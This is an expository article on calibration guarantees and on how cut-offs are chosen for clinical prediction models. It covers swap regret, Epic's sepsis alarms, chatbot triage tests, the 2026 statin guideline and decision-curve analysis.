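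Guaranteeing low swap regret for every user becomes harder with more than two outcomes. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reasonably fast algorithm for three outcomes, such as recovery, disability and death. It limits the swap regret of any user with k actions to about √(kT). For five outcomes, as in ADNEX, the limit grows to about k√T. A different algorithm keeps the √k factor for any number of outcomes, but it takes much longer to run, and the forecaster must know the largest number of actions any user has. By contrast, *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* cites proofs that full calibration with many outcomes can require exponentially many forecasts.

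### Checking whether a predictor keeps its promise

A hospital that buys a model cannot measure the model's calibration decision loss from any finite sample. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Each prediction occurs only once in any sample, so someone looking back could replace it with the outcome that followed. Some user therefore appears to lose at least 1/9 by relying on the model, however large the sample is.

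One solution is for each user to round the forecast to a grid before acting on it, so that many patients share the same value. The fineness of the grid depends on how miscalibrated the model is. Every user's swap regret is then at most four times the value of the new measure. Reducing the error in estimating this measure tenfold takes roughly 100 times as many patients, compared with 1,000 times as many for the best earlier measures with the same kind of guarantee.

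Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, instead ask how much a user could gain from a correction that never reverses the order of the predictions. A hospital can estimate this gain from a reasonable amount of data. It can also use isotonic regression to correct the predictions. This standard method merges neighbouring predictions whenever the observed frequencies are in the wrong order. Suppose patients with predictions of 10%, 20% and 30% have observed frequencies of 12%, 25% and 15%. If the last two groups are equally large, the method gives them both 20%. The paper proves that, with enough data, the corrected predictions serve every user nearly as well as the best order-preserving correction would.

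Rounding discards small differences between patients. Isotonic regression can't help when the true order of the risks differs from the predicted order, as it does for the last two sets in the example.

Multicalibration is harder to check because it involves so many groups. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* proves that estimating the usual measure of multicalibration error can be NP-hard, even when a computer can quickly find the best rule in the class. A search that finds no miscalibrated groups may therefore have missed some, and how much confidence it justifies depends on how thorough it was.

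### When equally accurate models recommend different actions

Suppose a hospital has two models for the patients in the diabetes example. One uses only age and predicts 20% for younger patients and 40% for older patients. The other uses only diabetes and predicts 20% for patients without it and 40% for patients with it. Both are calibrated, and every prediction in both is off by 10 points, so they are equally accurate. But a user with a 25% cut-off should treat an older patient without diabetes according to the first model and not according to the second.

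The hospital can check the records of the patients on whom the models disagree. Of the older patients without diabetes, 30% have the outcome, so both models are wrong about them. Correcting the second model's prediction to 30% for these patients makes it recommend treatment too.

An earlier method, Reconcile, corrects models like this wherever their probabilities differ by a lot. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2024) shows that Reconcile can make decisions worse. Suppose half the patients are healthy and half are ill. The first model gives the healthy patients a 40% chance of being ill and the ill patients a 20% chance. The second model gives them 60% and 40%. Reconcile can change the first model's predictions to match the second's, which improves its Brier score from 0.40 to 0.36. Before the change, a user who treats patients when their predicted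 chance of illness is above 50% treated no one and was wrong about half the patients. After the change, the user treats all the healthy patients and none of the ill ones.

Du and colleagues' own algorithm, ReDCal, takes the users' losses into account. It repeats four steps:

1. It finds the largest set of patients for whom the two models recommend different actions under one of the listed losses.
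2. It checks against the data which model is more wrong about the difference in loss between the two actions.
3. It shifts that model's predictions for the set so that they are right on average.
4. It makes the corrected predictions decision calibrated within the set, so that the change doesn't lead users to a worse action.

ReDCal stops when every such set is small. Du and colleagues prove that both models end up at least as accurate as before and that no listed user's loss rises by more than a small amount. They tested ReDCal on skin-lesion photographs with two neural networks, each about 88% accurate. It reduced the loss from decisions more than Reconcile did, but Reconcile improved the Brier score more.

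The builder has to list the possible losses in advance, so ReDCal gives no guarantee to a user whose loss isn't on the list. Agreement between the models also doesn't prove that they are right, because if both leave out the same risk factor, they can agree on the wrong action.

### Where the guarantees stop

An omnipredictor is only guaranteed to match the best rule in its comparison class. If the class contains only "treat everyone" and "treat no one", the 30% model counts as a perfect omnipredictor. The class also can't include a rule based on something missing from the records, such as a physical sign that only the surgeon sees.

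*Omnipredictors* shows that a predictor multicalibrated for a set of scores isn't guaranteed to do as well as rules that apply a cut-off to those scores. A builder who wants to match the rule "treat anyone with at least three points" should therefore include that rule in the class used for multicalibration.

All these guarantees hold on average over a population. Zhao and colleagues warn that a clinic can't turn them into a promise to an individual patient. The guarantees are also weaker for small groups. In *Omnipredictors*, the error bound for a group that makes up 1% of the patients can be 200 times the bound for everyone. The guarantees also hold only for the population that supplied the data.

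Most of the theory assumes that a user's loss depends only on the action and the outcome. This assumption fails for ovarian tumour surgery, where the cut-off for operating was a 20% risk for frail women and a 6% risk for fit women. Suppose a model gives 100 women a 15% risk, but the true risk is 25% for the 50 who are frail and 5% for the 50 who are fit. The model is calibrated for the 100 women together, but a surgeon who applies the right cut-off to each woman will operate on all the fit women and none of the frail ones, which is the wrong decision in every case.

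Multicalibration solves this if frailty is in the records and the builder includes it among the groups, because the surgeon can then trust the predictions for frail and fit women separately. It doesn't help when operations are scarce, because the loss from treating one patient then depends on who else is waiting, and the omniprediction guarantee covers only losses that add up patient by patient.

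Users must also choose the action with the best expected result. A surgeon whose utility function implies a 6% cut-off but who operates only above 20% will leave a woman with a 10% risk untreated, however good the prediction is. With a decision-calibrated predictor, the hospital can at least estimate the extra loss from this habit, because the predictor's loss estimates also hold for cut-offs that would suit other users.

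The guarantees also assume that the action doesn't change the outcome. Rivkin and colleagues allow outcomes to depend on earlier forecasts but not on the current one. At the hypothetical cancer centre, even a multicalibrated model would lose its guarantee once doctors withheld radiotherapy because of its predictions. The builder would need to predict outcomes under each treatment, with a guarantee for each set of predictions.

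The experiments provide little evidence of how these methods would work in a hospital. Zhao et al. and Du et al. tested their methods on stored photographs, mostly with random loss functions, although both also used one based on medical knowledge. No doctor acted on the predictions. *Omnipredictors* cites a real-world use of multicalibration from 2020 as evidence that it improves accuracy, not that it helps users with different loss functions. A more direct test would be to give the same predictor to several hospitals, ask each for its loss function, and compare the resulting decisions with those from a model trained for that hospital alone.

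## Cut-offs chosen before the user's costs are known

All the guarantees for many users assume that the user receives a probability and then applies a cut-off, but many users never see the probability. A nurse sees an alarm, a person reads a chatbot's advice to see a doctor this week, and a family doctor reads a guideline that recommends a statin. In each case, a person or a training process has already turned the prediction into a recommendation. That step sets how many false alarms are accepted to avoid one missed case.

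### Exchange rates implied by common rules

By the formula for personal cut-offs, a cut-off of t implies that one missed case is as bad as (1 − t)/t false alarms, which is nine at a 10% cut-off and about 32 at 3%. This ratio applies to patients right at the cut-off. Most flagged patients have higher risks, so the average number of false alarms per case caught is lower.

A hospital can also work out the trade-off between false alarms and missed deteriorations for a score that isn't a probability, by comparing two cut-offs. In the Minnesota data on Epic's Deterioration Index, lowering the cut-off from 68.3 to 37.4 caught about 30 more deteriorations per 10,000 scores and produced about 1,490 more false alarms. A hospital that prefers the lower cut-off implicitly accepts about 50 extra false alarms for each extra deterioration it catches.

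Builders and hospitals often choose cut-offs by statistical rules that don't account for costs. Figures in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) show what these rules imply. The researchers tested another Epic model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system, 5,832 involved sepsis.

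Maximising accuracy counts every error equally, which implies an exchange rate of one false alarm per missed case. For a rare condition, the most accurate choice can be never to raise an alarm. At a cut-off of 9, the sepsis model caught 82% of cases, but it missed about 1,000 and raised about 37,200 false alarms. Flagging nobody would have produced only 5,832 errors. No cut-off would have produced fewer, because at least half of the flagged patients at every cut-off did not have sepsis.

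The cut-off of 9 came from a rule based on the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Maximising the index treats one percentage point of sensitivity as worth one percentage point of specificity. At Mass General Brigham, a point of sensitivity was 58 sepsis cases and a point of specificity was 1,927 patients without sepsis, so the rule valued a missed case at 33 false alarms. If π is the share of patients with the condition, the exchange rate is (1 − π)/π. It therefore depends on how common the condition is and not on how much harm it does:

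| Patients and definition of sepsis | Share with sepsis | False alarms per missed case |
|---|---|---|
| All visits, research definition (Sepsis-3) | 2.9% | 33 |
| Admissions from the emergency department, same definition | 10.0% | 9 |
| All visits, definition for US hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 83 |

For admissions from the emergency department, the rule raised the cut-off from 9 to 18. Missed sepsis is no less dangerous in these patients, but under the rule one missed case counts as much as about a quarter as many false alarms.

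A limit on the number of alerts makes the exchange rate between false alarms and missed cases vary from day to day, just as the cut-off varies when operations are scarce. If a team can check 20 patients per shift, and the twentieth-highest risk is 4% on a quiet day and 10% during a flu outbreak, the limit implies that missing a case is as bad as 24 false alarms on the first day and nine on the second. A manager who sets the limit once, from the budget, may never notice how many cases it leaves unchecked.

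*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes a hospital where an earlier alert had lost clinicians' trust by going off too often. The hospital chose a cut-off of 5% for its next model to avoid alert fatigue. The model caught 76% of cases, short of the 80% target. If the model's probabilities were accurate, this cut-off meant that one missed case counted as much as 19 false alarms.

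### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, set its alarm at a score of 6. Its *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes the score as the percent chance that a patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. If the score is taken literally, using that cut-off means treating a missed case as about 16 times as bad as a false alarm.

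In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the university published a test of the model on more than 27,000 patients. At the cut-off of 6, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, or about seven false alarms for each case caught. An interviewee told MedCity News (2021) that the warnings were distressing nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient.

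Epic replied that the researchers had set a low cut-off, which would be expected to produce more false positives, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. But the cut-off they used, 6, was within the range that Epic recommended, as Jercich notes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher cut-off would have reduced the false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of the cases and would then have missed more. The model's AUROC was only 0.63, which means it ranked patients poorly, and changing the cut-off could not correct that.

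A fixed cut-off doesn't keep the workload fixed either. Michigan Medicine reports that sepsis alerts jumped across 24 hospitals when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because of cancelled operations.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. They tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had trained it locally. It ranked patients much better than the original, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. To compare the sites, the researchers found the cut-off that caught 60% of cases at each:

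| Health system | Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | Share of patients without sepsis flagged | False alarms per case caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 17% | About 7 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 12% | About 3 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 6% | About 3 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 4% | About 4 |

No single cut-off from Epic could have given the four health systems the same trade-off between sensitivity and false alarms. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic recommended a cut-off of 25 for a first evaluation and left the final choice to each health system. At 25, the model would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three. A shared sensitivity target would not solve the problem, because at 60% sensitivity Michigan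 would have about twice as many false alarms per case as Oregon or Emory.

The ratio of false to true alarms also depends on how alarms are counted. Tuttle and colleagues tested the version without local training on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. With a cut-off of 25 and each stay counted once, there were six false alarms for every true one. But the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. When the researchers instead checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, there were 24 false alarms for every true one. Wong and colleagues similarly found 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

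A hospital willing to accept ten false alarms per case would approve the cut-off if it counted stays and reject it if it counted alarms. Counting stays makes sense if the first alarm puts the patient on a watch list and staff can ignore the rest. If a nurse has to respond every time, the hospital should count alarms. Silencing repeat alarms reduces the work, but at Tufts an eight-hour silence lowered the hourly AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alarms suppressed later alarms that came closer to the onset of sepsis.

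### Chatbots that give triage advice

A chatbot that tells someone to see a doctor within two days has also applied a cut-off, although perhaps nobody chose it. Researchers usually test this advice on four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Four levels need three cut-offs, each with its own trade-off between overstating and understating the urgency.

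*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026 on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (52%), the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It advised a doctor's visit in 65% of answers about people who could have stayed at home. If 10 of every 1,000 users had an emergency and the other 990 needed no care, these rates would produce about five missed emergencies and 640 needless appointments.

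The tool was thus cautious at the bottom of the scale but not at the top. In some cases, the doctors who set the correct answers accepted either the emergency department or a visit within 24 to 48 hours. The tool recommended the later visit in 73% of these, so it doesn't seem to have treated a dangerous delay as much worse than a needless emergency visit. The prompt required one level of urgency but didn't specify how much worse one error was than the other. Some variations mentioned problems with insurance, transport or time off work, which make a visit harder for the patient. These had no significant effect on the advice, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect.

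The 52% figure is fragile. It comes from four cases about two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The tool made no such errors in 128 answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four cases to six other models:

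| Question | Answer | Emergencies rated less urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One of four letters | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

Every free-text answer counted as an error recommended same-day care, which the scale has no level for. The format can also have the opposite effect. In a separate test with an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in none of the 25 answers restricted to a letter. An error rate from one format is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot trades off the two errors in conversation.

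*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that when chatbots misjudged a psychiatric case, they usually rated it as too urgent. This was true of 763 of their 786 errors, and they rated only 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) as less urgent. This fits a view that missing an emergency is much worse than a needless referral, but the counts alone can't show how much worse, because they also depend on the mix and difficulty of the cases. The right answers are uncertain too, since any two clinicians agreed on a case's urgency only 63% of the time.

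Chatbots can differ in how well they tell urgent cases from less urgent ones, as well as in where they set the cut-off. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, compared three models on questions about breathing problems, with 150 answers from each. ChatGPT-5.5 gave 7 answers that weren't urgent enough and 8 that were too urgent, while Grok 4.1 gave 20 and 11. If Grok had differed from ChatGPT only in using a higher cut-off for urgent care, it would have given fewer answers that were too urgent. It made more errors of both kinds, so it was worse at telling the cases apart.

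Needless referrals matter because people may act on them. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a 2026 review, found rates of 2% to 17% for advice that wasn't urgent enough and 8% to 29% for advice that was too urgent. In one of the studies it covered, 60% of the people who received overly urgent advice intended to follow it.

A chatbot can leave more of the decision to the user than an alarm can. In the tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 60% of the free-text answers advised more urgent care only under a condition that the patient could check or report. A chatbot could also state how likely an emergency is, or ask how hard it would be for the user to get to a hospital.

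### How the 2026 guideline reset the statin cut-offs

The cut-offs for statins had to change because the risk calculator changed. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* (Wright, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) applied PREVENT and the older pooled cohort equations to 50,123 patients at Vanderbilt University's clinics. The average predicted ten-year risk was 3.6% with PREVENT and 7.5% with the older equations. Among the 36,430 patients not taking statins, 9,541 qualified under the older equations at the usual cut-off of 7.5%. With PREVENT and the same cut-off, 2,079 would qualify, a fall of 78%.

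The patients' health and the nominal exchange rate, about 12 needless treatments per missed case, were the same in both calculations. But the older equations overestimated risk, so the actual rate had been higher. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Saldivar Murphy, Hershey and colleagues, 2026) checked both calculators against ten years of follow-up in MESA, an American cohort study. Cardiovascular events were 50% to 64% as frequent as the older equations predicted. A stated risk of 7.5% therefore meant a real risk of roughly 4% to 5%, and doctors who followed the old guideline were accepting about 20 to 25 needless treatments per missed case. Keeping the 7.5% cut-off with PREVENT would have made the rule much stricter in practice.

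In March 2026, the American College of Cardiology, the American Heart Association and other societies published a guideline that adopted PREVENT with new categories. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, summarise the advice for each:

| Category | Ten-year risk, older equations | Ten-year risk, PREVENT | Advice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 5% | Below 3% | Lifestyle changes; a statin is reasonable for some people aged 30 to 59 |
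| Borderline | 5% to 7.5% | 3% to 5% | A statin is reasonable after discussion |
| Intermediate | 7.5% to 20% | 5% to 10% | A statin is recommended |
| High | 20% or more | 10% or more | A high-intensity statin is recommended |

The exception for people aged 30 to 59 applies if their LDL cholesterol is 160 to 189 mg/dL or their risk over 30 years is at least 10%.

Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026*, a short version of the guideline, gives two arguments for the new cut-offs. One is that a 3% cut-off on PREVENT would lead about as many US adults to consider a statin as a 5% cut-off on the older equations. The other is that, in randomised trials, statins did more good than harm in people whose ten-year event rate was 3% or higher.

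The argument for keeping prescribing stable isn't based on benefits or harms, so it would support keeping a bad cut-off as much as a good one. If the panel behind the old guideline meant to treat people from a true risk of 7.5%, keeping the number of people prescribed statins the same preserves the old calculator's error. Wright and colleagues report that some doctors wanted to keep 7.5% for this reason. These doctors also cited side effects such as muscle problems and diabetes, and an estimate that 78 people must take a statin to prevent one cardiovascular event.

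The trial evidence answers that objection because it concerns what happens to people at a given real risk. Both arguments support a cut-off of 3% today, but they would support different ones if a better calculator halved everyone's predicted risk again. Matching the numbers would then lower the cut-off to 1.5%, while the trial evidence would leave it at 3%.

Trials can't determine how much a patient should mind taking a statin. If the drug prevents a quarter of events, someone who considers ten years of tablets and possible side effects as bad as a one-percentage-point increase in risk has a personal cut-off of 4%, and should decline at 3% and accept at 5%. The borderline category suits such patients because the guideline recommends a discussion for people in it, rather than treatment for all of them. PREVENT also seems to underestimate risk in people who take no statin, so some patients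 just below 3% may need that discussion too.

### Why estimates of eligibility disagree

Published estimates of how the guideline changes the number of Americans eligible for statins range from 3 million fewer to nearly 25 million more. In *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) show that most of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "eligible". They used a national health survey and counted people who already take statins as well as those the guideline would newly cover.

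They estimate a fall of 3.0 million when counting only firm recommendations, which now start at 5%. Switching calculators at the old cut-off removes 10.4 million people, and lowering the cut-off from 7.5% to 5% adds back 7.4 million. Also counting everyone for whom a statin is considered reasonable gives a rise of 20.8 million instead. Most of that rise comes from the new rule on 30-year risk, because most people aged 40 to 59 have a 30-year risk of at least 10%.

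Two other studies of the same survey also count people for whom a statin is only reasonable. Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, estimate that the number of eligible people rises by 11.2 million and attribute 66% of the new eligibility to 30-year risk. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* reports a study by Sayed, Peterson and Navar that found a rise of nearly 25 million.

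| Estimate | People counted | What counts as eligible | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saldivar Murphy and colleagues | MESA participants, aged 45 to 84 | Firm recommendation from ten-year risk | 55.2% to 50.4% |
| Diao and colleagues | Adults aged 30 to 79 | Firm recommendation | Down 3.0 million (1.6 points) |
| Diao and colleagues | Adults aged 30 to 79 | Recommended or reasonable | Up 20.8 million (11.6 points) |
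| Spitz and colleagues | Adults aged 30 to 79, from a smaller sample | Recommended or reasonable | Up 11.2 million (14.5 points) |
| American College of Cardiology | Adults without cardiovascular disease or lipid-lowering drugs | Recommended or reasonable | Up nearly 25 million (15 points) |

The last three agree much better in percentage points than in millions. Spitz and colleagues' sample represents only 77.8 million people, compared with 180.2 million for Diao and colleagues. In the larger population, a rise of 14.5 points would be about 26 million people. Overall, slightly fewer people now have a firm recommendation, and many more have a reason to discuss statins with a doctor.

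Some losses are also smaller than they look. In MESA, 506 of 6,098 participants lost a firm recommendation for a statin and 215 gained one. But 452 of the 506 moved into the borderline category, where a statin is still reasonable. Of the 506, 4.9% had a heart attack, a stroke or a fatal coronary event within ten years. That is almost exactly the new cut-off for a firm recommendation and well above 3%, so many would have had good reason to take a statin after a discussion.

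A cut-off that keeps the total number of people treated the same can still change who is treated. At Vanderbilt, replacing the old calculator and its 7.5% cut-off with PREVENT and a 3% cut-off would raise eligibility by 32.7% among White patients and lower it by 4.7% among Black patients, so no single cut-off could restore the old totals in both groups. Unlike PREVENT, the older equations used race, and they gave Black patients higher risks. Diao and colleagues also found that firm recommendations fell by 4.3 percentage points among Black adults, compared with 1.6 overall.

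### Who should set the cut-off

Builders are poorly placed to set a final cut-off, because they don't know the local costs or how the score will behave at each site. But a small hospital may need the builder's help. With 2,000 admissions a year and sepsis in 3% of them, it would see about 60 cases. If the model caught 60% of these, the 95% margin of error on that figure would be about 12 percentage points. Epic can pool results from many hospitals and suggest a starting point. Publishing the expected cases caught and alarms raised at several cut-offs would help more, because each hospital could then compare them.

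A hospital is the natural choice to set the cut-off for alarms, because its staff have to answer them and it can measure how the model performs on its own patients. But its interests differ from its patients', because false alarms take up staff time while patients suffer most of the harm from missed cases. A hospital that limits alerts should therefore also report how many cases fall below the resulting cut-off.

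A guideline committee can review all the trials and give its reasons in public, which few doctors have time to do, but it can't know how each patient feels about taking a daily tablet. The 2026 statin guideline partly solves this by leaving the decision to doctor and patient when the risk is between 3% and 5%. Using a committee also doesn't fully separate the model's designers from the decision. Wright and colleagues note that PREVENT's lead developer was among those who had proposed lowering the cut-off to between 3% and 5%.

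Patients should set their own cut-off when they bear most of the consequences and there is time to talk. This is the case with statins, where a few weeks' delay matters little. A sepsis alarm does not fully meet either condition. Responding to it takes a nurse's time away from other patients. Dutta and colleagues also cite evidence that each hour's delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, and at Tufts the alarm typically came only two hours before sepsis began, so asking each patient first would use up much of the warning time.

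Urgency justifies a fixed cut-off when waiting for the patient's view would do more harm than occasionally acting against it. This is easiest to defend when the action imposes little burden and is reversible. A bedside check or a blood test meets this condition, and few patients would refuse one. Intensive care doesn't, because former patients disagreed widely about what chance of survival would make it worthwhile. A hospital can therefore use one cut-off to decide whom a nurse should check, and still ask the patient or family before starting intensive treatment.

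Chatbots are harder to fit into this scheme because no nurse checks the patient after the chatbot gives advice. The company that trains the model sets the balance between missed emergencies and needless referrals for millions of people, often without stating it. For possible emergencies, a fixed and deliberately low cut-off is reasonable, since a delay can be fatal and the user may be too ill to discuss preferences. The company should publish that cut-off, or at least its target rates for both errors. When a problem can safely wait a week, the chatbot has time to ask how much trouble and expense a visit would involve and let the person decide.

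## Testing a model when users' costs are unknown

A hospital needs to know whether a model is worth using before it sets a cut-off, and a builder usually has to test the model before knowing who will use it. Both can evaluate the model without knowing every user's costs. They can calculate how much good it would do at each of several plausible cut-offs, and compare this with treating everyone and treating no one.

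### What accuracy and the AUROC leave out

Accuracy is the share of cases a model classifies correctly. Wynants and colleagues report the accuracy of ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, at different cut-offs among women of whom 41% had cancer. Accuracy was about 86% with a cut-off of 31% and about 76% with a cut-off of 6%. Operating on everyone would have been right for only 41% of the women. But for a user who would accept 16 needless operations to find one cancer, the 31% cut-off does less good than operating on everyone.

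Accuracy can also fall when a model gets better. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a second group of 894 women who had 23% more cancers than the ADNEX model predicted. Recalibrating the model to bring its risks closer to the observed frequencies reduced its accuracy at the 10% cut-off, because accuracy counts a needless operation as much as a missed cancer.

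ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in these women. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would not change the AUROC, but it would put even women who almost certainly had cancer below a 10% cut-off. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

### Deriving net benefit

Suppose that following a model means treating TP patients who have the disease and FP patients who don't, out of n patients in total. As before, B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H the harm of treating a healthy one. Compared with treating no one, the total gain is TP · B − FP · H. Dividing by n · B gives the gain per patient, measured in sick patients treated:

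net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · (H/B)

By the cut-off formula, H/B is t/(1 − t) for a user with cut-off t, so

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · t/(1 − t)

The tester needs only the threshold probability, t, from the user. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero. If a share π of patients have the disease, treating everyone has a net benefit of π − (1 − π) · t/(1 − t). A perfect model would have a net benefit of π.

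For the user who accepts 16 needless operations per cancer found, each needless operation counts as a sixteenth of a cancer treated. ADNEX's published sensitivity and specificity give these results for 1,000 women, 410 of whom have cancer:

| Whom to operate on | Cancers treated | Needless operations | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a predicted risk of at least 6% | 402 | 230 | 0.387 |
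| Everyone | 410 | 590 | 0.373 |
| Women with a predicted risk of at least 31% | 361 | 89 | 0.355 |
| Women with a predicted risk of at least 41% | 340 | 71 | 0.336 |
| No one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A builder could easily set the default cut-off at 31%, which misclassifies the fewest women, or at 41%, the share who have cancer. Per 1,000 women, the 31% cut-off avoids about 501 needless operations compared with operating on everyone, but it misses 49 cancers. This user would accept 31 missed cancers to avoid that many operations, so the model with a 31% cut-off is worse than no model by the equivalent of 18 missed cancers. With a 6% cut-off, the same model is better than operating on everyone by the equivalent of 14 fewer missed cancers.

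### Decision curves

A decision curve plots net benefit against the cut-off, so that users can find their own position on it. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced the method in 2006. Each point assumes that the user acts at cut-off t and also weighs false positives by t/(1 − t). The table gives four points on the curve for ADNEX, with the builder's 31% default added for comparison:

| User's cut-off | Needless operations accepted per cancer | Model with the user's cut-off | Model with the 31% default | Operating on everyone |
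|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 16 | 0.387 | 0.355 | 0.373 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.378 | 0.351 | 0.344 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.352 | 0.339 | 0.263 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.253 | 0.272 | −0.180 |

All four users do better by using the model with their own cut-offs than by operating on everyone or no one. Only users with cut-offs below about 9% do worse with the default than by operating on everyone.

In the last row, the default does better than the user's own cut-off because the model underestimated some women's risk. About 79 in every 1,000 women had predicted risks between 31% and 50%, but about 49 of those 79 (62%) had cancer. This lowers the model's net benefit, which is calculated on the assumption that users take the stated risk at face value.

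A related measure, expected cost, assumes that users can adjust the cut-off at which they act. The tester adds up the harm from both kinds of error and picks the cut-off that makes the total lowest. In the second group of women, a user who considered a missed cancer nine times as bad as a false positive would have done best by acting at a predicted risk of 6% instead of 10%. Expected cost is the fairer test for a hospital that can recalibrate the model, and net benefit is fairer for one that will use the model unchanged.

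A model can have a positive net benefit and still not be useful. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, tested a model of breast cancer recurrence within five years. Its net benefit was positive up to a cut-off of 79%, but below 38% it was no better than treating everyone. Their other example, a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack, was better than treating everyone at every cut-off. It overestimated risks above 20%, but this mattered little because it was accurate between 5% and 10%, where doctors are more likely to change their decisions. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* mentions a prostate cancer model that did worse than giving every man at elevated risk a biopsy, because it underestimated the risk of cancer.

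Decision curves assume that a hospital can treat everyone above the cut-off. If it can treat exactly K patients, the users' costs stop mattering for the choice between models, as Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show. Let P be the number of patients with the disease, c the cost of a false positive and 1 − c the cost of a false negative. The total cost is

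c · (K − TP) + (1 − c) · (P − TP) = c · K + (1 − c) · P − TP

Only TP depends on the model, so every user should prefer the model that finds the most sick patients among its top K.

### Asking for a range of cut-offs

A builder who can't get a utility function from every user can still ask for the lowest and highest cut-off that anyone might reasonably want, usually by asking how many needless treatments people would accept per necessary one. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from several countries led to a range of 5% to 40% for choosing advanced over conservative surgery. A 5% cut-off means accepting up to 19 needless operations per cancer, and a 40% cut-off means accepting up to 1.5. Wynants and colleagues suggest that the upper end should rarely exceed 50% for a severe illness, since few people think a missed case is less harmful than a false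 alarm.

Some people find it easier to respond to a stated risk than to compare the two errors directly. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. His answer implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

Researchers can also infer cut-offs from what doctors recommend. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* describes a study in which doctors read simulated cases of raised eye pressure and said whether they would recommend treatment, without having to estimate any risk. They were most likely to recommend it at about the risk that experts and formal analysis supported. But some doctors recommended it in most cases and others in almost none, so a range of cut-offs based on two or three doctors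 could easily be too narrow.

Group discussion can bring out the reasons for such differences. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, adapted a formal consensus method for this purpose, and observe that few earlier methods gave satisfactory results or were widely adopted in practice. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, a review, found only five studies of the probability at which doctors would start tuberculosis treatment. Most compared doctors' intuitive cut-offs with cut-offs calculated from the weights they gave to benefits and harms. Asking both ways is an easy check on a doctor's answers, since a large gap between them suggests that the doctor hasn't settled on either.

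All these methods can be used with patients too, and should be when patients bear the consequences. Riley and colleagues recommend consulting clinical experts and patient focus groups before calculating net benefit. The order matters because a researcher who has already seen the curve can pick a range where the model looks good.

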